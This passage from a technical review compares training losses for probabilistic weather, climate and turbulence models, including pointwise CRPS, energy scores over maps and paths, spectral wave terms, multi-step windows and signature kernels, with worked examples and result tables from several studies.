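FGN, a weather model from Google DeepMind, avoids this failure with a loss that also scores each point separately. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) train it on the fair CRPS, using two sampled forecasts per training example and averaging the score over all locations, variables and heights with fixed weights.

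FGN predicts about 87 million values for each six-hour step, but all the randomness in a step comes from 32 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. These numbers rescale and shift the internal signals in every layer of the network, in the same way at every location.

Alet and colleagues think this design probably explains the coherent maps. They speculate that, with so few random numbers and the same operations applied everywhere, the easiest way to get all the marginals right is to model how the points depend on each other. In the storm example, a network that already computes how storms move could use its noise to shift the storm. They acknowledge that this is an intuition, not a guarantee.

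We can make one part of the argument exact in a simplified case. Suppose every output has variance 1 and is a weighted sum of the 32 random numbers. With n outputs, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix add up to n, and at most 32 of them are above zero. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all squared correlations, is therefore at least n²/32. Dividing by the n² pairs gives

root-mean-square correlation ≥ 1/√32 ≈ 0.18.

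Independent errors at every point are then impossible, whatever the weights. A nonlinear network can avoid this limit. For example, if z is a random angle, cos z, cos 2z and cos 3z are uncorrelated, although all three come from one random number. But to do this for millions of points, a network's outputs would have to oscillate very quickly as the noise changes.

A small noise vector therefore discourages dependence that is too weak but not dependence that is too strong, since a single random number is enough for the model to forecast rain in all three towns or in none.

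### How realistic are the maps?

Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model that uses diffusion to learn the joint distribution of the next weather map. Both models produced 56-member ensembles for 2023. The patches in the table range from 120 to 3,828 kilometres across.

| Quantity | Average reduction in CRPS compared with GenCast |
|---|---|
| Values at single points | 6.5% |
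| Averages over patches | 8.7% |
| Maxima over patches | 7.5% |
| Wind speed at 10 metres, from its two components | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential (a measure of height) between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

FGN's dependence can't be badly wrong, or its patch scores would suffer as EasyUQ's did. But the results don't show that it models dependence better than GenCast, because its marginals are also better, and its gains for patches and derived quantities are about the same size as its gain at single points. Separating the effect of dependence from that of the marginals would require giving both models the same marginals.

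FGN's final training stages also run the model over several steps, which could provide an indirect signal about dependence. A smaller version without multi-step training still beat GenCast on almost every measure, so the coherence does not require that training.

Alet and colleagues checked FGN's power spectra, which measure how much a map varies at each wavelength. The spectra generally match those of real weather up to 15 days ahead, but some smooth variables have too much power at wavelengths around 100 kilometres. Other variables show faint honeycomb patterns that follow the mesh on which the network does its calculations. Alet and colleagues suggest that the noise vector may be slightly too small, which would force false correlations between nearby points.

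WeatherNext 3 extends FGN's approach to hourly forecasts, satellite-based rainfall and weather stations, and still trains with a separate CRPS for each value. It adds a second source of shared randomness by switching off random parts of the network. Both samples in a training example use the same reduced network, but in real forecasts each ensemble member uses its own. This widens the ensemble, which would otherwise be too narrow because the network fits its training data better than new weather.

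Rasp and colleagues found hexagonal patterns in individual members, even though the model's pooled scores for rainfall were good. More seriously, in the station forecasts a given member tends to be warmer or colder than the ensemble mean across the whole globe, and this offset jumps every six hours, when the model draws a new noise vector. Rasp and colleagues attribute such faults to the pointwise loss, which lets the model "cheat" on the covariance.

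Suppose the true forecast errors at 10,000 stations are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Their average then has a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees. If the forecast includes a shared offset that accounts for 4% of the variance at each station, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.2 degrees, 20 times too large. The sum of the CRPS values stays the same because each station's marginal forecast is unchanged. This fits Rasp and colleagues' finding that the quantiles of the ensemble are largely free of artefacts. The forecasts remain useful for the temperature in one place at one time, but are less reliable for the change from one hour to the next.

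### The same network with two losses

A better test of the loss is to change only the loss. *STIPP* (Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that corrects weather forecasts for 122 stations in the French Alps. The model produces 42 hourly values of temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation for every station at once, about 20,000 numbers. Like FGN, it uses 32 random numbers and trains on two samples.

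The main version minimises the energy score of each 42-hour series, separately for every station and variable. The CRPS version minimises the average CRPS over the same values. The table compares their 16-member forecasts for 2024, with the energy score computed across all stations at one time and the variogram score across small groups of neighbouring stations. Each cell lists the main version first and the CRPS version second.

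| Variable | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.76 / 0.76 | 10.70 / 10.80 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Humidity | 4.74 / 4.75 | 69.18 / 69.75 | 1.51 / 1.54 |
| Wind | 0.63 / 0.62 | 9.46 / 9.52 | 2.33 / 2.47 |
| Precipitation | 0.10 / 0.10 | 2.81 / 2.92 | 2.03 / 2.07 |

The two versions' marginals are almost equally good, so the CRPS does not favor either. Training on the energy score slightly improved the modeled dependence between stations, although neither loss scores that dependence directly.

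The difference is clearer over time, where the CRPS version varies too little from hour to hour. In one precipitation forecast for Zermatt, its members are smooth curves that stay in nearly the same order, more like quantiles than possible sequences of rain. They resemble the fully coupled completion, in which each path keeps the same percentile throughout. This completion has the right marginals and needs only one random number, so neither the CRPS nor a small noise vector rules it out.

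The energy-score version is more realistic but still too smooth, especially for wind and precipitation. Landry and colleagues suggest that the noise vector may be too small for such irregular series. They also point out that models like FGN build a forecast one step at a time, which imposes a structure that STIPP lacks. Their result is strong evidence that shared, low-dimensional noise is not enough on its own for a model to learn joint structure.

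### Scoring waves as well as points

Noise that varies from place to place carries the opposite risk. Alet and colleagues note that it introduces variation at fine spatial scales. ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS, which learns from the almost-fair CRPS at each point, uses this kind of noise and has a filter in its architecture to suppress small-scale noise. The joint structure of AIFS-CRPS is hard to compare with WeatherNext 3's. Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3's CRPS was about 10% lower than that of AIFS's second operational version in the first forecast week, but that comparison covers only marginal scores.

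McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, change the loss instead of adding a filter. ACE2.5 is a weather and climate model from the Allen Institute for AI that forecasts one day at a time and also feeds in noise that varies across the globe. Its training loss adds a term for spatial waves:

loss = 0.9 × mean CRPS over points + 0.1 × 90 × mean energy score over wave coefficients.

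The training code writes each map as a sum of wave patterns of different sizes. Each wave has a complex coefficient that gives its strength and the position of its crests. The loss treats the coefficient's real and imaginary parts as a path of two values and computes the fair energy score of that path. The factor of 90 brings the two terms to a similar size.

McGibbon and colleagues also trained the same model without the wave term:

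| Measure | CRPS and wave term | CRPS only |
|---|---|---|
| Error in 10-year mean temperature | 0.20 K | 0.94 K |
| Error in 10-year mean precipitation | 0.34 mm/day | 0.65 mm/day |
| Ensemble spread divided by error after 5 days | 0.97–1.00 | 0.89–0.93 |

The CRPS-only model produced too much small-scale noise. The differences in mean climate were much larger than those between four training runs of the full model, which stayed below 20%. Even the marginals became worse, because each day's map is the input for the next, which spreads the noise to every variable.

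This comparison is better evidence for the wave term than ACE2.5's most prominent result, that it retains 86% of the small-scale variation in precipitation, compared with 36% for its predecessor. The predecessor was a deterministic model that minimised squared error, so the two models differ in more than the wave term.

These results suggest that how noise enters a network influences which errors remain after training with a pointwise loss. Dependence was too strong in WeatherNext 3's station forecasts and in STIPP, where all locations share the same noise, and too weak in ACE2.5, where the noise is local. The models differ in many other ways, so a proper test would vary only the noise.

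### What a spectral term can and cannot identify

A field of two values has two wave coefficients, one proportional to the sum of the values and the other to their difference. Scoring the coefficients separately is enough to distinguish forecasts A and B, as the earlier rotation by 45 degrees showed.

Other errors remain invisible. Suppose forecast C gives equal weight to the paths (0, 1), (2, 0), (1, 3) and (3, 2), and forecast D gives equal weight to (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 3). They have no path in common, but they agree on everything in this table:

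| Quantity | Equally likely values under both C and D |
|---|---|
| First value | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Second value | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Sum | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| First value minus second | −2, −1, 1, 2 |

A loss that combines pointwise CRPS with a separate score for each coefficient gives C and D the same score for every outcome. The energy score of the whole path distinguishes them. If C is the true distribution, the expected energy score is 0.954 for C and 1.106 for D.

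In general, ACE2.5's wave term can identify the distribution of each coefficient but not how different coefficients depend on each other. This is enough for a normally distributed field whose statistics are the same everywhere, because the coefficients of different waves are then independent. A forecast for a particular day rarely meets those conditions. If the uncertainty is concentrated around one storm, the coefficients of many waves have to depend on each other in the right way to keep it there. The loss also scores each variable separately, so it doesn't directly penalise a wrong relation between, say, wind and temperature.

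Scoring all the coefficients together would remove these gaps but add nothing to the ordinary energy score, because converting maps into waves is essentially a rotation, which leaves distances between whole maps unchanged. Separate scores are useful because they give weak waves more influence. A wave with a tenth of another's amplitude contributes only a hundredth as much to a squared distance, but a tenth as much to an average of separate scores.

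Comparing average power spectra, as in the checks on FGN, is an even weaker test because it ignores where the crests are. A map with a single sharp spike and a map of random noise can both have a flat spectrum. The comparison can therefore reveal a fault but can't prove that the maps are realistic.

### Scoring all locations together

EnScale, Schillinger and colleagues' own model, uses the energy score of the whole map. It turns the coarse output of global climate models into daily maps of four variables over Central Europe. Each map has 128 by 128 points for each variable, so the final distance covers 65,536 values. Converting these values to a common scale first keeps any one variable from dominating.

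The Euclidean distance can hide many errors in a path this long, but Schillinger and colleagues train EnScale in separate stages, each with its own energy score. The first stage generates maps of 8 by 8 points. It has only 256 values, so fine detail cannot obscure errors in the large-scale pattern. The later stages double the resolution four times and add separate noise at every grid point. The energy score penalises this noise if it doesn't combine into realistic patterns.

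The strongest competitor was a version of CorrDiff, a diffusion model, that drew new noise for each day. It did better than EnScale on calibration, spatial structure and extremes, and about as well on the energy score and the relations between variables. EnScale needed about a tenth of the computation. Its results show that training on a joint score is practical for large maps, but the competitors differ from EnScale in architecture as well as loss, so we can't tell how much the joint score contributed.

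### Pointwise refinement of a model that already produces paths

PathFM combines the two approaches. It first learns from complete paths by flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise gradually into a path. Yao and colleagues then distil this slow generator into a fast one that produces a path in a single step. In a final stage, they add the fair CRPS at each time step, estimated from eight paths, and keep the distillation loss, which still compares the fast model with the original.

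The next table shows the effect of 2,000 updates on the smaller PathFM model. Marginal skill is measured on fev-bench and path skill on fps-bench, and higher is better for both.

| Training | Marginal skill | Path skill |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 0.4471 | 0.5221 |
| More distillation only | 0.4471 | 0.5189 |
| More distillation with pointwise CRPS | 0.4488 | 0.5248 |

The pointwise term improved both measures slightly. Some of the gain in path skill may come from better marginals, which affect all six path-skill scores. PathFM had already learned dependence from complete paths, so the result is not evidence that a model can learn dependence from pointwise CRPS.

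Yao and colleagues also tested whether a loss for whole paths would work better. Starting again from the distilled model, they kept the pointwise CRPS and added either the energy score or the CRPS of the path's mean and maximum:

| Refinement loss | Path skill | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise CRPS | 0.5252 | |
| With energy score | 0.5253 | 0.00002 (−0.00079 to 0.00080) |
| With CRPS of mean and maximum | 0.5221 | −0.00317 (−0.00589 to −0.00103) |

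The energy score made no measurable difference. The other addition made the paths worse, even though the CRPS values of the total and the maximum are two of the six components of path skill. Yao and colleagues therefore kept the pointwise loss. Their test used 2,000 updates, compared with 100,000 in the final model's refinement stage, so the energy score might still help in a longer run.

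## What does training on several time steps at once add?

Many models build a path one step at a time, using each generated value as the input for the next. We can train such a model on single steps, or have it generate several steps and score them together. Longer runs reveal errors that build up when the model works from its own output, but they take more memory and their gradients can become unusable.

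### Three losses for the same model

Three training losses are possible:

- The one-step loss starts from the observed value at one time and scores the forecast for the next.
- The windowed loss starts from one observed value, runs the model for w steps, scores each step separately and averages the w scores.
- The whole-path loss uses the same run but scores all w steps as a single vector.

Suppose demand starts at 1 and moves to 0 or 2 with equal probability on the first day. Model A repeats the first day's value on the second day, while model B switches to the other value. Their two-day forecasts are the same A and B as before, and the outcome is again (2, 2).

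| Loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, averaged over both days | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Windowed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole-path | 0.707 | 1.293 |

Only the whole-path loss scores the two generated days jointly. The one-step loss also distinguishes A from B, but by giving each model the observed first day and scoring its forecast for the second. The windowed loss cannot distinguish them on this run because their marginals are the same.

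If a model applies the same rule every day, however, the error can show up in other windows. In a window that starts at 2, B forecasts 0 for the next day, while real demand stays at 2. More generally, the true transition minimises all three expected losses if the process is Markov (the current state contains everything relevant to the future) and the model can represent that transition from every state.

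The one-step and windowed losses lead to different models when the real process has memory that the model lacks. Suppose demand changes by the same hidden amount on two successive days, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The total change then has a standard deviation of 1 after one day and 2 after two. A memoryless model adds an independent normal change with standard deviation s each day. The one-step loss is lowest at s = 1, which gives a two-day standard deviation of 1.41. The two-day windowed loss is lowest at s = 1.23, which makes the first day's forecast too wide but raises the two-day standard deviation to 1.75.

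Neither choice gives the right dependence. The true correlation between the total changes after one and two days is 1, but in the model it is 0.71 for any s. A whole-path loss would penalise this error, but only a model with memory could remove it.

### A century of simulated turbulence

Fluid simulations face this problem because a coarse grid leaves out small eddies that persist and affect the larger flow. A closure is a model of these missing small-scale effects. In *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, Brolly (2026) used the windowed energy score to train neural-network closures for an idealised ocean. The coarse model had a grid of 64 by 64 points and two-hour steps. A simulation on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points supplied 100 years of data for training and another 100 for testing.

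The stochastic closure received a new random field at every step, and Brolly trained it with the fair energy score of four runs per window. Each score covered the whole map at one time, so the loss measured dependence across space but not between times. The deterministic closure used the same network without the random field and minimised the Euclidean distance to the true map. The training windows ranged from a single two-hour step to 100 days.

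Longer training windows improved the stochastic closure's forecasts, but the gains levelled off at several weeks. The stochastic closure also had better energy scores than the deterministic one at every lead time from 1 to 30 days, although this comparison puts any forecast without spread at a disadvantage.

The 100-year runs are a stronger test. Brolly compared the kinetic energy of the simulated and true flows at each length scale, measuring the error as the average squared logarithm of the ratio of the two energies. The last column gives this error as a typical factor by which the energy was wrong.

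| Closure | Windows that led to unstable runs | Lowest energy-spectrum error | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 0.229 | 1.61 |
| Deterministic | under 4 days | 0.056 | 1.27 |
| Stochastic | under 2 days | 0.0037 | 1.06 |

One-step training failed even with a stochastic closure. The deterministic closure did best with a training window of about 24 days and became too smooth with longer ones. Even with the 24-day window, it had too little energy at scales below about 25 kilometres.

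Brolly explains that nobody can predict the exact state of a chaotic flow far ahead, so at long lead times the single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the long-run average, whatever the starting state. The network uses the same weights at every step, so training on these distant targets also damps the flow at earlier steps. Brolly proves a similar result for other losses that compare one forecast map with one true map, including those with an added penalty for unrealistic wave amplitudes.

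The energy score doesn't have this problem. As the lead time grows, the part of the expected score that depends on the closure approaches half the energy distance between the model's long-run distribution and the true one, provided the model and the true system each converge to a long-run distribution and some technical conditions are met. Realistic variability then lowers the loss.

The improvement is large enough to be convincing, but the effect of window length is harder to isolate. Brolly lengthened the window in 29 phases, with one pass through the data per phase, so models with longer windows had probably also trained for longer. Brolly also chose the best windows using the same spectrum errors that the table reports, although this is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference between the two closures.

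### A closure trained on whole paths

In *Score-Based Stochastic Closure Modeling via Offline Indirect Learning and Online Data Assimilation*, Dong, Yang and Wu (2026) use a whole-path loss for two-dimensional turbulence. Their closure is a diffusion model whose random inputs are correlated over time, which gives it some memory. Each training window lasts 0.4 seconds and has two target maps, at 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. The loss combines both maps into one vector, computes the fair energy score of four runs, and adds a penalty for rough closure fields.

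The closure is trained only on maps of the resolved flow. To see how much accuracy is lost this way, Dong and colleagues trained the same network directly on 64,000 pairs, each a map and its true closure field. Such fields usually aren't available outside simulations. They measured the error of the ensemble mean relative to the size of the true field, so a forecast of zero everywhere would score 1. After 10 seconds, the error was 0.58 for the closure trained on paths, 0.39 for the one trained directly, and 1.17 for a conventional deterministic closure.

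They also tested whether the models still worked after a change in the physics. For this comparison, they chose versions of the other learned models whose errors at 0.2 and 0.4 seconds were similar to those of the path-trained closure. The last two models in the table replace the physical solver with a neural network.

| Error after 10 seconds | Original conditions | Smaller-scale forcing | Higher viscosity |
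|---|---|---|---|
| Path-trained closure | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Directly trained closure | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Deterministic network | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Diffusion network | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The path-trained closure has the lowest error in every column, but it leads the directly trained one partly because the matching replaced the version that had reached 0.39. The large advantage over the neural networks after the changes is mainly evidence for keeping the known physics in the solver. The errors are averages over only four starting states.

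The longest runs lasted 20 seconds. By then, the ensemble's spread was close to its error (the ratio of error to spread was 1.08). This is encouraging for a model trained on 0.4-second windows, but it is little evidence of stability over much longer periods.

Neither closure study compares the windowed and whole-path losses on the same model. The comparison would take little extra work, because both losses can use the same runs. If dₜ is the distance between two paths at step t, the windowed loss averages the dₜ, while the whole-path loss uses √(d₁² + … + d_w²). So the two losses also weight the steps differently. If the distances are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the last step accounts for 53% of their sum but 75% of the sum of their squares. A fair test would need to separate this change in weighting from the effect of scoring dependence.

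### When one step is enough

EnScale-t, a version of the climate model EnScale, shows that one-step training can produce realistic sequences. EnScale generates each day's regional map from that day's output of a global climate model, independently of other days. EnScale-t also uses the previous day's regional map, which is the true map during training and the model's own generated map afterwards.

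Schillinger and colleagues compared how strongly values on consecutive days correlate. The table shows the average error in this correlation. Negative numbers mean that the generated days are too weakly correlated.

| Variable | EnScale | EnScale-t | CorrDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Precipitation | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| Wind | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Solar radiation | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

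The original CorrDiff reuses the same noise for every day of a generated series, which makes most variables too persistent. EnScale-t's correlations stayed close to the true ones at lags of up to 20 days. This improvement came with a small loss of accuracy on individual days, with an energy score of 174.3 for temperature compared with EnScale's 170.5. EnScale-t took 31 hours to train, compared with 26 for EnScale.

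Schillinger and colleagues report that the generated series remained stable over several years. They suggest that the global climate model helps because it supplies new information about the large-scale weather every day. The turbulence closures received no such information, which may be why one-step training worked for EnScale-t but failed for the closures. Linking only the coarsest maps from day to day and generating the finer detail independently gave very similar results, so most of the benefit came from linking the coarsest maps.

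### Learning to track a hidden state

A windowed loss suits problems where the target is a separate distribution at each time. A filter, for example, estimates the current state of a system from all the noisy observations so far. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* trains a network to do this. At each step, a known model moves every ensemble member forward, and the network then adjusts the members to the new observation. The loss is the energy score against the true state, averaged over simulated runs of 60 steps.

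The true filtering distributions are unknown, but training needs only one draw from each, and the simulated state is such a draw. The paper proves that minimising the expected windowed loss recovers the correct distribution at every step in the window. The proof assumes that the network can represent the exact update and that the ensemble is infinite.

In one test, the state is a position v on a circle, and v doubles at every step with a little added noise. The observation is a noisy measurement of cos(2πv), which is the same for v and 1 − v, so the correct distribution often has two peaks. After 200 steps, more than three times the training length, the learned filter still reproduced both peaks with ensembles of 10, 30 or 100 members. The same network trained on the error of the ensemble mean failed to reproduce them, as did four conventional filters with at least 300 members.

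These distributions describe the state at each time separately. They don't show how likely a whole history of hidden states is, which would require a joint score.

### Memory and exploding gradients

Differentiating through a run normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the length of the window and the number of runs. With Brolly's longest windows, each update used four runs of 1,200 steps in each of four windows, or 19,200 evaluations of the network. Long windows also leave fewer separate examples. The 100 years of training data contain 438,000 two-hour steps but only 365 separate windows of 100 days.

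Storing only some of the steps and recomputing the others during the backward pass saves memory but takes more time. Dong and colleagues instead skip part of the backward pass. Their 0.4-second window contains 400 solver steps, each with 32 steps of the diffusion model. They run all of them forward but differentiate through the diffusion model at only one solver step in eight, chosen at random, and multiply those steps' contributions to the gradient by eight. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes individual gradients noisier.

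Chaos causes a different problem. Suppose a model doubles the state at every step and adds a parameter θ, keeping only the fractional part. Away from the jumps, the effect of a small change in θ on the state after w steps is multiplied by

2^w − 1.

The factor is 1,023 after 10 steps and about a million after 20. The energy score's gradient with respect to each generated value is bounded, but the chain rule multiplies it by this growing factor. The expected loss may still change smoothly with θ, because large positive and negative gradients nearly cancel over many runs. A training batch contains too few runs for them to cancel reliably.

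Observations can keep the growth under control. If each new observation removes 60% of the difference caused by changing θ, the remaining difference follows

new difference = 0.4 × (2 × old difference + change in θ).

It levels off at twice the change in θ. Distant steps then have little influence, so cutting the gradient off after a limited number of steps should lose little. *Learning Probabilistic Filters* does this while the filter itself runs without interruption, but does not claim that the shortened gradient is unbiased. A free-running forecast has no observations to correct it, so cutting off the gradient may discard effects that matter. Brolly instead lengthened the window gradually to make training more stable.

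### Paths in continuous time

Some models describe a path in continuous time with a stochastic differential equation,

dX = a(X) dt + b(X) dW,

where W is Brownian motion and neural networks supply the drift a and the volatility b. The Euclidean distance between two such paths depends on the times at which we record them. Issa, Horvath and colleagues (2023), in *Non-adversarial training of Neural SDEs with signature kernel scores*, instead use a kernel score that compares the paths' signatures.

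The signature is an infinite list of integrals along a path. The first entries are the total changes in each coordinate, and later entries capture the order of the changes. Suppose the sales of two products both rise from 0 to 1. The integral

∫ x₁ dx₂

is 1 if the first product's sales rise before the second's, and 0 if they rise afterwards, although the total changes are the same. With time included as an extra coordinate, the signature and the starting value determine the path.

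The kernel k is the inner product of two signatures, and it can be computed without listing their entries by solving

∂²k/∂s∂t = (x′(s) · y′(t)) k,

with k = 1 wherever s or t is at its starting time. The resulting score is strictly proper for distributions on a compact set of paths. Its drawback is the cost, since comparing two paths of 1,000 steps requires a grid of a million cells.

*Efficient Training of Neural Stochastic Differential Equations by Matching Finite Dimensional Distributions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that scoring two times at once is enough for continuous Markov processes. Its loss picks two times at random, applies a strictly proper score to the joint distribution of the values at those times, and averages over all such pairs. The average is strictly proper because the two-time distributions determine the starting distribution and every transition, which together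 determine a Markov process. The computation per path grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square.

Training on one time step at a time would not be enough to learn how quickly a process's correlation with its past decays. Suppose a stationary process has mean 0, variance 1 and correlation e^(−κ|t − s|) between times s and t. Its distribution at any single time is the same for every κ, but its joint distribution at two different times depends on κ.

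Training on two time steps at once is not enough for processes with longer memory, such as the earlier example where the number of busy days is always odd. It is also not enough for coarse turbulence models, where the unresolved eddies carry memory from one step to the next.
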